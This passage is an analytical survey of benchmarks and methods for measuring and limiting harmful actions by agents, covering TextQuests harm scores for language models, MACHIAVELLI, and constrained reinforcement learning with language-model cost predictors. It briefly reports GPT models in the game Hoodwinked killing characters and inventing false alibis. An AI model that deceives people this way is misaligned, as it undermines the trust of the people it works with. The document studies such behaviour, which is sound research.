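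All this knowledge came from labels in the benchmark's training games, and the test uses new games but the same categories of harm. In that respect the method resembles POLCO more than CMPS, whose classifier learned from stories about everyday life.

### TextQuests, with no rule against harm

TextQuests, a benchmark that Phan and colleagues presented in the summer of 2025, has language models play the 25 Jiminy Cricket games. It calculates the harm score from the labels that students wrote into the games' source code.

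At each step the model receives the full history of the game, writes a brief explanation and issues one command. A run lasts up to 500 steps. Progress is the percentage of a game's essential checkpoints that the model reaches, and harm is the total severity of its harmful actions, averaged over the games. The prompt tells the model to finish the game and does not ask it to avoid hurting anyone, so no harmful action is labelled as a hazard and any restraint has to come from the model itself.

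Phan and colleagues ran each model once without help and once with InvisiClues, Infocom's official booklets of graded, often cryptic hints.

| Model | Progress (%) | Progress with clues (%) | Harm | Harm with clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 61.4 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 15.9 | 25.6 |
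| GPT-4.1 | 22.8 | 37.5 | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 10.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.0 |

Without clues, no model finished a single game. With them, GPT-5 finished five.

A model's progress in the games did not reliably predict how much harm it did. Without clues, Grok 4 and o3 made almost the same progress, but Grok 4 did 63% more harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made less than a third of GPT-5's progress and did more harm. Each setting was run only once, so small differences could be due to chance, but the gap in harm between Grok 4 and o3 persists with clues.

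In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a public dashboard that gives newer models a Risk Index score, with lower scores being safer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score, 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro, which led the dashboard's ability rankings, came ninth. The index averages six tests. Two are MACHIAVELLI and the TextQuests harm score, and the other four cover help with virology, resistance to jailbreaks, overconfidence and lying under pressure. So the 33.6 can't be compared with GPT-5's 17.2, and a model could earn a good average while behaving badly in the games.

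The TextQuests score adds up labelled events without separating deliberate cruelty from blunders, although the newsletter describes it as measuring how likely a model is to take "intentionally harmful actions".

### Why these totals don't fit beside those from 2021

GPT-5's harm score of 17.2 is about nine times the 1.90 that CMPS achieved on the same games. Almost everything else about the two experiments differs, so the scores don't show that GPT-5 behaves nine times as badly.

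| | Jiminy Cricket, 2021 | TextQuests, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest episode | 100 actions | 500 steps |
| Starting point | Five points, from 0% to 80% of a walkthrough | The beginning |
| Harm in the main score | To others only | All harmful actions, with no stated exception for harm to the player |
| Practice | 15,000 training steps | None |
| Progress | Share of remaining points | Share of checkpoints |

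Phan and colleagues recommend dividing harm by the number of steps when episodes differ in length. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 3.4 per 100 steps and Grok 4 scores 6.1. If the 2021 episodes ran to their full length, CALM scores 3.1 and CMPS scores 1.9, so GPT-5 appears about as harmful as CALM, which has no moral filter.

Even the rates are only a rough guide. Hendrycks and colleagues found that starting partway through the games increased the number of different moral events CALM encountered by 240%. The difference in categories may matter more. The player's own death has the highest degree of harm, 3, so if TextQuests includes it, an agent that takes risks but harms no one else could still receive a high harm total.

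TextQuests also lets the model return to any earlier step, as human players do with saved games. This raised progress by more than 10 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. It also lets a model attack a character, see what happens and go back to before the attack. As the score is defined, the attack would presumably still count, and a second attempt would count again.

### Ignorance, necessity and indifference

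A model that steals a lamp may not recognise the theft, may recognise it but need the lamp to finish the game, or may recognise it and take the lamp without needing it. All three cases get the same harm score but call for different remedies, and better moral knowledge would help only in the first.

The human walkthroughs from 2021 score 14.12, which gives some idea of how much harm is necessary. A perfect player would therefore not score zero. GPT-5 exceeded 14.12 after 38% of the checkpoints, although the wider definition of harm may account for part of the excess.

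The clues provide better evidence, because they give a model information about puzzles and leave its moral knowledge mostly unchanged. If most harm were necessary for progress, a model that got twice as far should do considerably more harm. Grok 4 nearly doubled its progress with the clues, but its harm went from 30.4 to 31.4. o3 also nearly doubled its progress, and its harm fell slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did follow the expected pattern, with harm rising from 15.9 to 25.6. Much of the harm that Grok 4 and o3 did without clues probably came from being stuck and trying things.

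Longer runs support the same conclusion. Phan and colleagues extended the limit to 800 steps for five models. Without clues, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 2.2 percentage points of progress, while its harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8. This was an increase of about 8 per 100 extra steps, compared with about 3 per 100 before the extension. GPT-5's rate hardly changed. Phan and colleagues also noticed that models repeat old actions more often as the history grows. A harmful action would add to the score each time it was repeated.

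Some of the models' apparent ignorance may be poor memory. They sometimes falsely recalled picking up objects they had never touched, and in *Zork I* they misremembered where they had dropped a matchbook. A model that correctly classifies theft as wrong could still take someone's lamp if it lost track of who owned it.

Comparing agents in MACHIAVELLI helps separate the three causes a little further. The oracle knows every label, so the harm it still does is mostly what it could not avoid by choosing well one scene at a time. The agent with α at 1 ignores points but relies on an imperfect classifier, so its extra harm comes mainly from the classifier's mistakes. The reward is a further cause of harm for the agent trained for points.

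| Behaviour | Trained for points | Classifier alone (α = 1) | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 162 | 50 | 30 |
| Deception | 142 | 65 | 34 |
| Stealing | 134 | 71 | 43 |

For killing, removing the points led to a drop of 112, and replacing the classifier with perfect labels led to a further drop of 20. Removing the points also made more difference than perfect labels for deception and stealing, though by a smaller margin. The split is approximate, because different choices lead to different scenes and an agent that chooses by probability will sometimes pick an action its classifier disfavours. Still, an agent that went on maximising points would not kill less just because it could recognise every killing.

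Park and colleagues describe a case where ignorance is an especially poor explanation for the models' behavior. In *Hoodwinked*, a text game, one player is secretly assigned to kill the others, and after each death the group votes on whom to banish. OpenAI's GPT models often killed someone when alone with them and then denied it. When a witness accused GPT-4's character of a murder in the hallway, the model replied that she had been in the bathroom the whole time. It's hard to produce a false alibi like that without some information about how people react to murder. But the role required the killing, and few people would think badly of a human who played it the same way.

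A direct test would ask the model to judge each command before issuing it, under two prompts, one that says only to finish the game and one that also asks it to avoid unnecessary harm. If the model judged a command harmful and unnecessary but still issued it under the second prompt, neither ignorance nor the goal would explain the choice well. TextQuests uses only the first prompt. The ethical prompt in MACHIAVELLI is close to the second, but the player in the ten-game comparison was Llama 2, whose violations fell from 104 to 97 while it scored about as well as chance.

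## Language models that judge whether a rule has been broken, 2024

In the text games, language models either judged behaviour by general moral standards or chose the actions themselves. Lou and colleagues used them more narrowly, to check whether an agent had just broken a particular rule. The result of this check replaces the designer's cost function throughout training. By contrast, POLCO's interpreter needed correct masks from the designer before it could predict costs.

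As in HazardWorld, the rule determines a true cost, but here the agent never receives that cost, even in training. It learns instead from an estimate, ĉ, which comes from comparing a sentence that states the rule with one that describes what the agent is doing.

### From two sentences to a cost

People don't always state rules clearly, so GPT-3.5 first rewrites each rule in a shorter form. For example, the rule "Your boots can take lava and grass, but you can't swim" mentions both safe surfaces but not the dangerous one. A good short version would be "Do not go into water." To write it, the model has to connect swimming with water, which draws a little on the language model's prior knowledge.

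A second, much smaller language model turns the short version into an embedding. Lou and colleagues call this model BERT, after the family it belongs to. They fine-tune it on pairs of rules with a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for giving similar embeddings to rules that mean the same thing:

L = (1/n) Σ ½ (Y − cos(h₁, h₂))²

Here n is the number of pairs, and h₁ and h₂ are the embeddings of each pair's two rules. The target Y is 1 if both rules forbid the same thing and 0 otherwise. If two rules about lava have a cosine similarity of 0.7, the pair adds ½ × 0.3², or 0.045, to the sum. If a lava rule and a water rule also have a similarity of 0.7, the pair adds ½ × 0.7², or 0.245, so training pushes their embeddings apart.

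The agent's situation also has to become a sentence. A program called a descriptor reads the agent's observation and action and fills in a template that the designers wrote beforehand. The same encoder turns this description into an embedding, and a threshold T decides the cost:

ĉ = 1 if cos(h_rule, h_scene) > T, and 0 otherwise

Lou and colleagues set T to 0.4 in a grid world and 0.55 in a robot simulation.

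### On the lava or next to it

Suppose that the short version of a rule is "Do not step on lava" and the threshold is 0.4. The similarities below are invented.

| Description of the scene | Similarity | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The agent is standing on lava" | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| "The agent is standing next to lava" | 0.46 | 1 | 0 |
| "The agent is standing on grass" | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

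The first prediction is a correct detection and the second is a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would remove the false alarm, but it might also miss real violations. If, for example, "The agent picks up the key while on lava" had a similarity of only 0.44 because half of the sentence is about a key, no threshold would get both cases right.

Such mistakes are likely because similarity between embeddings depends heavily on topic. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested whether embeddings place a sentence such as "The horse is white" closer to its negation, "The horse is not white", or to another sentence whose similarity to the first people had already rated. The negation was closer in 99.27% of cases when people had rated the other sentence as very different, and in about half of cases when they had rated it as roughly equivalent. Cao did not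 test the encoder used in the lava experiments, but a description such as "There is no lava here" could plausibly cause a false alarm there too.

The method also depends on the encoder's poor handling of negation. "Do not step on lava" and "The agent is standing on lava" describe opposite behaviour, but the method works only if the encoder scores them as similar. An encoder that handled negation perfectly might place the rule closest to a description of an agent obeying it.

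### How the predicted cost enters training

Lou and colleagues put the predicted cost into PPO-Lagrangian and left its other settings alone. The agent maximises

R(π) − λ Ĉ(π), where Ĉ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ĉₜ ]

The multiplier λ is updated as usual, but from the predicted total. The policy network also receives the rule's embedding, so one network can learn to follow different rules. True costs are used only to evaluate the agent.

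The grid world is a version of the one in HazardWorld, with the same ball, box and key. Their value shrinks over time to a tenth of the original, and an episode lasts at most 300 steps. In the "random" layout, lava, water and grass are scattered around. In "longpath", lava covers everything except one winding path.

In the robot simulation, SafetyGoal, a robot drives to a goal that moves each time the robot reaches it. The hazards are labelled poisonous, burning, radioactive or biological. The easy level has 8 hazards, the medium level 16 and the hard level 24. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. In both environments, every episode has a rule against one kind of hazard, taken from that environment's set of 20 rules.

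### Against agents that knew the true cost

Lou and colleagues compared their agent with three others. Plain PPO ignored costs, while PPO-Lagrangian and CPO learned from the true costs. All the agents trained to obey the rules received the rule's embedding. The researchers tested CPO only on the robot tasks and did not test POLCO, so the study doesn't show directly that pre-trained models work better than POLCO's interpreter.

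The paper reports its main results, from four runs per method, in graphs without exact figures. Across the two grid layouts and three robot levels, the agent with predicted costs, like the agents with true costs, learned to break its rules less often than plain PPO did. In some tasks, it broke them less often than the agents with true costs did.

In the random layout, both PPO-Lagrangian and the new agent even earned more reward than plain PPO. Lou and colleagues explain that an agent that finishes quickly breaks fewer rules and also earns more. But plain PPO's rewards also shrank with time, so it had the same incentive to finish quickly. The penalty for breaking rules may have pushed the other two agents more strongly towards a route that plain PPO failed to find.

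Surprisingly, the estimated cost produces safer behaviour than the real one. Lou and colleagues suggest that the predictor sometimes flags risky but permitted actions, such as walking along the edge of a cliff, which makes the policy more cautious. They measured the predictor's accuracy in the random layout, with and without the contrastive fine-tuning. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real violations that the predictor catches.

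| | Precision | Recall | F1 (combines both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With fine-tuning | 89.8% | 98.0% | 93.7% |
| Without fine-tuning | 87.4% | 86.6% | 87.0% |

For every 100 real violations, the fine-tuned predictor would detect 98 and raise about 11 false alarms. It would therefore count about 109 violations instead of 100, which has roughly the same effect as cutting the budget by 8%. That alone would make the agent only slightly more cautious.

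The effect could grow as the agent improves, though. Suppose it initially breaks its rule in 100 of every 1,000 steps. Eleven false alarms in the other 900 steps is a false alarm rate of about 1.2%. If training reduces the violations to 10 per 1,000 steps and the false alarm rate stays the same, the predictor will raise about 12 false alarms and only 10 correct ones. More than half of the predicted cost would then come from steps in which the agent broke no rule, and the agent could reduce it further only by staying farther from lava.

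A later multi-agent system gives this explanation some support. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Wang, Fang and colleagues use similarity as a sign that a situation is relevant to a rule, and a separate language model gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the agent broke it. When they removed that answer and relied on similarity, the average reward fell from 11.6 to 5.1, while the cost fell only from 5.8 to 4.8. They describe the resulting agent as "overly cautious".

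### When false alarms make an agent less safe

False alarms don't always make an agent more cautious. In the longpath layout, every square of the safe path borders lava. Suppose the safe path takes 20 steps, a shortcut across the lava takes 6, and the predictor flags both lava and the squares next to it.

| Route | True cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 0 | 20 |
| Shortcut over lava | 6 | 6 |

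The shortcut now has the lower predicted cost and also reaches the reward sooner. A larger λ would only strengthen the agent's preference for it. The same error that makes an agent careful in an open room can therefore make it reckless in a narrow corridor. A cost that increased with the seriousness of the situation might help, but the threshold gives a near miss and a violation the same penalty.

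The published results don't show how often this happened. The full method still averaged 3.2 violations per episode in longpath, where lava is the only hazard. If a third of the episodes had a rule against lava, those episodes would have averaged nearly 10 violations each.

### What each language model contributed

Lou and colleagues also removed GPT-3.5 in longpath and gave the original rules directly to the encoder. The reward stayed about the same, but violations rose from 3.2 to 6.8 per episode and the cost predictions became much less accurate. GPT-3.5's shorter versions of the rules evidently made the comparison easier.

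They then replaced the encoder with an LSTM, the older type of network used in POLCO, and trained it with the same contrastive loss. Its cost predictions were so poor that training collapsed. When the agent received true costs instead, it did very well with the LSTM. The policy could therefore use the LSTM's output to identify which rule applied, but the LSTM couldn't compare a rule with a scene.

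This is the clearest evidence that pre-training mattered, although the LSTM had little chance to learn how to compare a rule with a description of a scene. The contrastive loss uses only pairs of rules, so it does not teach that comparison. The pre-trained encoder could have learned it during pre-training, while the LSTM started from random weights and had 10 rounds of 128 pairs. The LSTM might have done better with more examples, including descriptions of scenes.

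Lou and colleagues also tried a simpler design in longpath, asking a large language model whether the described action breaks the rule. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the agent had the lowest reward and the highest cost of the methods they compared there. GPT-4 missed far fewer violations, and the agent learned a reasonably safe policy but still did worse than with the similarity score.

That ranking probably depends on the models available at the time. Wang and colleagues later added a yes-or-no judge, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, to work alongside the similarity score. Asking a model directly also has an advantage in principle, because the model can answer that standing next to lava is allowed, whereas a similarity score has no separate way to express permission.

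### Does the method need no knowledge of costs?

Lou and colleagues emphasise that their method needs no true costs at any stage of training or evaluation. This is correct in that the agent never receives a true cost, but the designer still supplies much of the knowledge that a cost function would contain.

Most of the hazard information is in the descriptor, which describes the agent's situation in text. An ordinary cost function that penalises steps on lava has to check whether the agent's square contains lava, and the descriptor has to make the same check to produce the sentence "The agent is standing on lava". The language models then judge whether this fact matters under the current rule. This saves work when people phrase rules in many ways, but somebody still has to program the detection of lava.

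The fine-tuning also needs a person or program to label which pairs of rules forbid the same thing. These labels are much easier to produce than POLCO's masks. With 20 rules there are only 190 different pairs, so if the training pairs came from those rules, each would have appeared about seven times. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on a separate set of rules, which better tests whether the encoder can handle new wording.

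The designer also has to choose the threshold. The two environments needed different values, and it's hard to choose a good one without some examples of violations.

Suppose broken glass is on the floor and the rule is "Don't drive over the glass." If no template mentions glass, the description might be "The robot is moving across open floor." Its similarity to the rule would probably be low, so the robot could drive through the glass at no predicted cost. Even a model that judged language perfectly would make the same mistake, because the description doesn't mention the glass. Lou and colleagues criticise cost functions because their designers must know every harmful object in advance, but the person who writes the templates has much the same problem.

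The method makes the omission easier to repair than it was in POLCO. A designer could add one check and one template. The encoder has some information about the word "glass" from its earlier training, so it might also match the new description to rules about shards or sharp objects.

Lou and colleagues note that an image-captioning model could write the descriptions instead of a template. That would remove the fixed list of objects, but such models learn from captions with reporting bias, which could make them leave out the hazard. Wang and colleagues still used a rule-based descriptor, which they call "hand-engineered and therefore brittle". A description of a single moment also omits earlier events, so it can't show whether an agent broke a rule such as Dong and colleagues' "Don't drive car after you drink wine".

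All the hazards in these experiments are *described* hazards, because the rule names or implies them. As in HazardWorld, nothing else counts as a hazard. If the rule forbids radioactive objects, the correct predicted cost for driving through burning ones is 0.

With a small change, the experiment could test unlabelled hazards. The agent could receive the same general rule in every episode, such as "Avoid anything that could hurt you", while the templates named the objects without calling them hazards. The predictor would then need to score "The robot is touching a fire" high and "The robot is touching a cushion" low. If it did, the knowledge that fire is dangerous would have come from the language model, although the designer would still have supplied the word "fire".

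## Rules about past events, several agents and cost code, 2024 to 2026

"Don't drive car after you drink wine", an example from Dong and colleagues, forbids a sequence of two acts that are usually harmless separately. The method of Lou and colleagues can't apply this rule correctly because it compares a rule with a description of one moment, and a description of somebody driving doesn't show whether they drank earlier. The method therefore either penalises sober drivers or misses drunk ones.

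POLCO could follow sequential rules in HazardWorld because one of its networks summarised the agent's past, but its interpreter learned from masks based on the true cost. Dong and colleagues wanted a single method that could handle any rule about past events without labels for every dangerous object. They call their method the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT), where a trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in a run.

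The paper introduces more than 200 rules. Most resemble HazardWorld's, but some require arithmetic. In one, the agent starts with 20 health points, loses some with every step on lava or grass, and must not die. One step on lava does not break this rule by itself, so the method has to keep a running total of the health lost.

### Matching a run with the rules it broke

TTCT has two encoders. BERT, the pre-trained language model that Lou and colleagues also used, turns the rule into an embedding L. A causal transformer, a type of network also common in language models, reads the run step by step. After each step t it outputs an embedding Hₜ, which depends on everything up to that step and nothing later. The similarity between run and rule is

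sₜ = k · cos(Hₜ, L)

where k is a positive number that training adjusts. Training pushes this similarity up when the run has broken the rule.

Suppose the rule is "Don't touch lava after you touch grass", and an agent crosses floor, lava, grass, floor and lava again. Only the second lava square breaks the rule, because the agent hadn't touched grass when it crossed the first.

The first loss compares the finished run with many rules at once. TTCT converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1, using the same softmax formula that CALM applies to Q-values. It then measures how far these shares p are from target shares q:

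L(MC) = ½ [ KL(p, q) for each run across rules + KL(p, q) for each rule across runs ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two sets of shares are equal. The targets are higher for broken rules than for unbroken ones. If the batch contains the grass-and-lava rule, "Don't touch lava" and "Don't touch water", the targets are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, because the example run broke the first two rules. Shares of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 give a divergence of 0.17, while shares of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 give about 0.002.

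This loss looks only at the end of the run. A second one, the within-trajectory loss, teaches the encoder when the violation happened:

L(WT) = −(1/T) [ Σ log(1 − pₜ) over steps before T + log p_T ]

T is the step where the agent first breaks the rule, and pₜ is step t's share of the run's total similarity. The loss is small when nearly all the similarity falls on the last step. The shares below are invented.

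| Step | Agent is on | Encoder that notices only lava | Encoder that remembers the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Floor | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Lava | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 3 | Grass | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 4 | Floor | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 5 | Lava | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Loss | | 0.29 | 0.07 |

The agent stands on lava at steps 2 and 5, so an encoder must account for the grass in between to reduce this loss much further.

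### Spreading the cost over earlier steps

A correct violation detector would still give the agent very little to learn from. The cost would be 0 for the first four steps and 1 for the fifth, so it would not show that stepping on the grass had increased the risk.

Dong and colleagues therefore added a cost assignment component. One small network predicts a total cost Ĉ from the rule alone. Another predicts a cost ĉₜ for each step from the rule's embedding and the run's embedding at that step, weighted by their similarity. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, and training makes them agree:

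L(CA) = (Σ ĉₜ over steps before T − Ĉ)²

If Ĉ is 0.60 and the first four steps cost 0.02, 0.03, 0.45 and 0.08, the sum is 0.58 and the loss is only 0.0004. The grass correctly receives most of the cost.

But the loss would be the same if the 0.45 fell on the harmless lava at step 2. It would also be close to zero if both networks predicted almost no cost, because it compares their predictions only with each other and not with real violations. The information that assigns the cost to the grass must therefore come from the embeddings.

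This worked surprisingly well in the examples that Dong and colleagues show. With the rule "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!", the predicted cost rose when the agent stepped on lava, and rose slightly again as it walked across plain floor towards the grass. With a limit of eight steps on lava, the predicted cost was highest at the eighth step, since one more would break the rule.

While the agent learns its task, TTCT combines the two components into one cost, which is 1 if sₜ reaches a threshold and the assigned cost ĉₜ otherwise. The policy network also has its own copies of the encoders, so the agent can remember whether it has touched grass.

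### Fewer violations than with the true cost

Dong and colleagues tested TTCT in HazardWorld's grid and in a simulated robot task. They trained agents with three safe algorithms: PPO-Lagrangian; CPPO-PID, which damps oscillations in the multiplier λ; and FOCOPS, which works out an ideal constrained policy and then fits the network to it. With each algorithm, they trained agents separately on the true costs and on TTCT's costs. An episode ends when the agent breaks its rule, so the average cost is the share of episodes with a violation.

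| Task | Algorithm | True cost | TTCT | TTCT without cost assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | PPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 28% | 56% |
| Grid | CPPO-PID | 40% | 28% | 52% |
| Grid | FOCOPS | 58% | 48% | 43% |
| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian | 26% | 19% | 35% |
| Robot | CPPO-PID | 35% | 11% | 29% |
| Robot | FOCOPS | 41% | 10% | 23% |

TTCT had fewer violations in all six comparisons, with rewards about as high or higher. Dong and colleagues report violation rates "up to 4.0x" lower, which matches the last row. In the other five rows, the factor ranges from 1.2 to 3.2. The 4.0x figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the baseline in that row, the FOCOPS agent with the true cost, did worse than plain PPO, which wasn't trained to obey the rule and broke it in only 32% of the robot episodes.

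As the last column shows, most of the improvement came from cost assignment, which spreads the cost over earlier steps. Averaged over the six rows, the violation rate was 44% with true costs, 40% with TTCT's violation detector alone and 24% with the full method. The detector alone was therefore about as useful as the true cost. FOCOPS in the grid is an exception, though removing cost assignment there also cut the reward by about half.

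### How a less accurate cost can teach more

In a test on recorded runs, the detector caught 98% of violations, but only 81% of its alarms were correct. That works out to about 23 false alarms for every 100 real violations.

It can still train an agent better because the true cost gives so little information about any one action. Suppose that stepping on grass early in a run raises the chance of a later violation from 10% to 30%. An agent that learns only whether each run ended in a violation would need about 30 runs with the grass and 30 without before that difference was twice its standard error. It also has to estimate the effect of every other kind of step while its own behaviour keeps changing. A cost given when the agent steps on the grass provides the same information immediately.

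*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) found a similar problem in a task without any language. Its agents had to pass through a particular corner on the way to another one. Two standard algorithms received a delayed penalty for the whole run when they took a shortcut, but they did not reliably learn to make the detour.

The dense cost changes the problem. Walking on grass is allowed, but an agent that needs to cross grass and never goes near lava would be penalized for taking a safe route. With unlimited training, the true cost should do at least as well as the dense cost. The advantage in the table comes from agents with limited experience.

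Cost assignment doesn't depend on language either. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, start from labels that mark whole runs as acceptable or unacceptable. Their model predicts the probability that a run has not yet broken the unknown rule, and writes it as a product of one factor per step:

P(no violation) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_T

Each factor is between 0 and 1. If four steps have factors of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the probability is their product, 0.1, and the last two steps account for the drop below 1. Training compares this product with the real label, which grounds the step costs more firmly than in TTCT. In 12 simulated control tasks, the method was competitive with some methods that had access to the true cost. Low and colleagues caution that the learned costs are useful substitutes but may not recover the hidden ones.

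### Using TTCT in a new grid

Dong and colleagues also used a cost predictor that they had trained in HazardWorld's grid, without further training, in a grid called LavaWall, where a wall of lava with one gap separates the agent from its reward. They did train the policy in LavaWall, so the experiment tested only whether the cost predictor transferred. The agent's violation rate was low and comparable to that of an agent with the true cost.

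The paper describes LavaWall as having different hazardous materials, but the only one it names is lava, which the first grid also contained. The test is good evidence that the predictor can handle a new layout, but not that it could recognise a new kind of hazard.

### Where the training pairs come from

TTCT learns from runs, each paired with a rule the run broke. To make these pairs, Dong and colleagues had a random agent explore, then used a program to analyse the runs and describe them with prewritten templates. But to pair a run with "After walking past lava, don't go back to the water", the program must detect that the agent touched lava and later touched water, which is the same check a cost function for the rule would make.

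TTCT's developers also wrote a checker by hand for each rule, to supply the true costs for comparison. TTCT doesn't use these costs while the agent learns its task, but its developers had to know what every violation looks like to build the training data. They then split the pairs at random into training and test sets, so the detector's score doesn't show how well it would handle rules that weren't in its training data.

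Broken glass would be as much of a problem here as for the earlier methods, because none of the recorded runs contains any.

### Costs for several agents

Wang and colleagues applied natural-language constraints to teams of agents. They released a first version of their method, SMALL (Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints), in 2024 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2026.

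SMALL turns the rule and a description of each agent's surroundings into embeddings, much as Lou and colleagues' method does. A small language model then answers whether this agent is breaking the rule. The cost for agent i is

ĉᵢ = vᵢ · max(0, mᵢ)

where vᵢ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and mᵢ is a score that rises with the similarity between rule and description. Suppose two robots must stay out of the blue circles, and the numbers are as follows.

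| Robot | Position | v | m | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Inside a circle | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | Just outside a circle | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Similarity alone would have given robot B almost as high a cost as robot A. With the extra answer, robot B incurs no cost for passing close to the circle.

The agents share one reward, and training maximises that reward minus λ times the sum of their costs. A budget on this sum limits the team's total cost but not each agent's share. If two robots each enter a circle five times, the total is the same as if one enters ten times and the other never does, although the risk to a person near one of the robots may differ.

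### Balls, robots and the Highway Code

Wang and colleagues built LaMaSafe, a benchmark with three environments. In the first, a grid, each agent looks for its own ball while avoiding whichever of lava, water and grass the rule names, and the agents must not collide. In the second, simulated robots drive or walk to moving goals among hazards and vases. In the third, five learning cars share a motorway with five other cars and have to obey rules from the UK Highway Code. A crash adds 5 to the cost, and any other violation adds 1.

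Traffic rules are a good test of language because they depend on context. Under the rule "keep left unless overtaking", for example, whether a car may use the next lane depends on what the cars around it are doing.

The main comparison is with MAPPO and HAPPO, two multi-agent versions of PPO. These are the results for two four-legged robots on the easiest level, averaged over three training runs:

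| Agents | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL with HAPPO | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| SMALL with random numbers in place of the rule's embedding | 13.9 | 34.5 |

SMALL cut violations by 74% and reward by 7%. On the motorway, reward fell by 10–15% in some cases. When random numbers replaced the rule's embedding, violations rose above HAPPO's, so the embedding's content matters.

HAPPO is a weak baseline, though, because it received the rule's embedding but no penalty for breaking the rule. The first version of the paper has a harder comparison, between SMALL and agents that learned from the true cost. Most of the SMALL agents did about as well or slightly worse. A few did better, and Wang and colleagues suggested this was because SMALL wrongly accepted some risky but rewarding actions. Lou and colleagues had given the opposite explanation for their own agent's advantage over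 true costs, that false alarms made it more careful, but neither group tested its explanation.

The evidence for the yes-or-no judge is also mixed. Dropping the answer v from the formula made the agents overly cautious, with slightly fewer violations. In a second test, Wang and colleagues removed the language model that gives the answer, and the cost rose from 5.8 to 10.8. The paper describes both tests as relying on the encoder alone, yet their results point in opposite directions. They may differ because the second test also removed the step that shortens the rule. The full method's cost also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.2, so the slight drop in the first test may be chance.

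SMALL evaluates each moment separately, so it would have the same trouble with the wine example as Lou and colleagues' method. Its tasks mostly involve local dangers, such as a circle on the floor or a robot that comes too close. Wang and colleagues leave rules that apply to a whole group, such as limits on a shared resource, for later work.

### Writing the cost function as code

Asking a language model about every step is slow. Two robots in an episode of 1,000 steps need 2,000 answers. Wang and colleagues used a small model, but a large one would be expensive. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) estimates that a single GPT-4 call takes 1 to 10 seconds and costs 1 to 10 cents, so the episode would cost $20 to $200. A simple function written in code runs in microseconds.

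Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, have the language model write the cost function once, before training starts. Their full method, PROCO, is meant for offline learning, in which the agent learns from recorded data and can't try things out.

Recordings from careful operators contain few accidents, so an agent that learns only from them is not trained to avoid states from which an accident is inevitable. For example, if a person stops a robot just before it hits a wall, the last recorded state counts as safe, even though without the person the robot would have hit the wall whatever it did next. Xue and colleagues call such states infeasible.

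PROCO's prompt contains the rule, an explanation of every number in the agent's observation, and a request for a Python function that returns 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. It also includes instructions for the model to be "a little more conservative" and to count situations close to a violation as unsafe.

The program then tests the function on recorded data. It should flag all of 100 unsafe examples and between 10% and 30% of the safe ones. If it doesn't, the model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times. In one task, a robot pushes a box and must stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards and not touch any pillars. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote three versions:

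| Version | Flags a hazard within | Flags a pillar within | Safe examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | In the target range |

False alarms help in the next stage, where PROCO learns a model of how the robot moves, simulates what could happen after each recorded state, and uses the cost function to label the results. Suppose the robot is 0.48 metres from a hazard and slides 0.10 metres closer with each step, unable to stop. The simulation finds a violation after two steps if the limit is 0.30 metres, but after one if it is 0.45 metres. Simulation errors build up with every step, and Xue and colleagues simulate only one step in practice.

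The tests on data can also reveal problems that aren't visible in the rule. For a walking robot with a speed limit, the first function matched the written rule and left a 5% margin, but it caught only 98 of the 100 unsafe examples. The observation gives the speed at the end of a step, and the robot had sometimes gone faster during the step. The model then widened the margin to 10% and later to 15%.

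### Much safer, and much less useful

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing offline algorithms and tested them on 17 simulated tasks, using recordings with every violation removed. A cost of 1 or less counts as safe.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Safe tasks | Reward with PROCO | Cost with PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |
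| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |

Safety improves greatly, but reward falls by between 50% and 72%. Some of the lost reward came from breaking the rules, so a safe agent couldn't have earned it. Still, in one navigation task CAPS with PROCO had a cost of zero and a reward of 0.02, which suggests that the robot hardly did the task.

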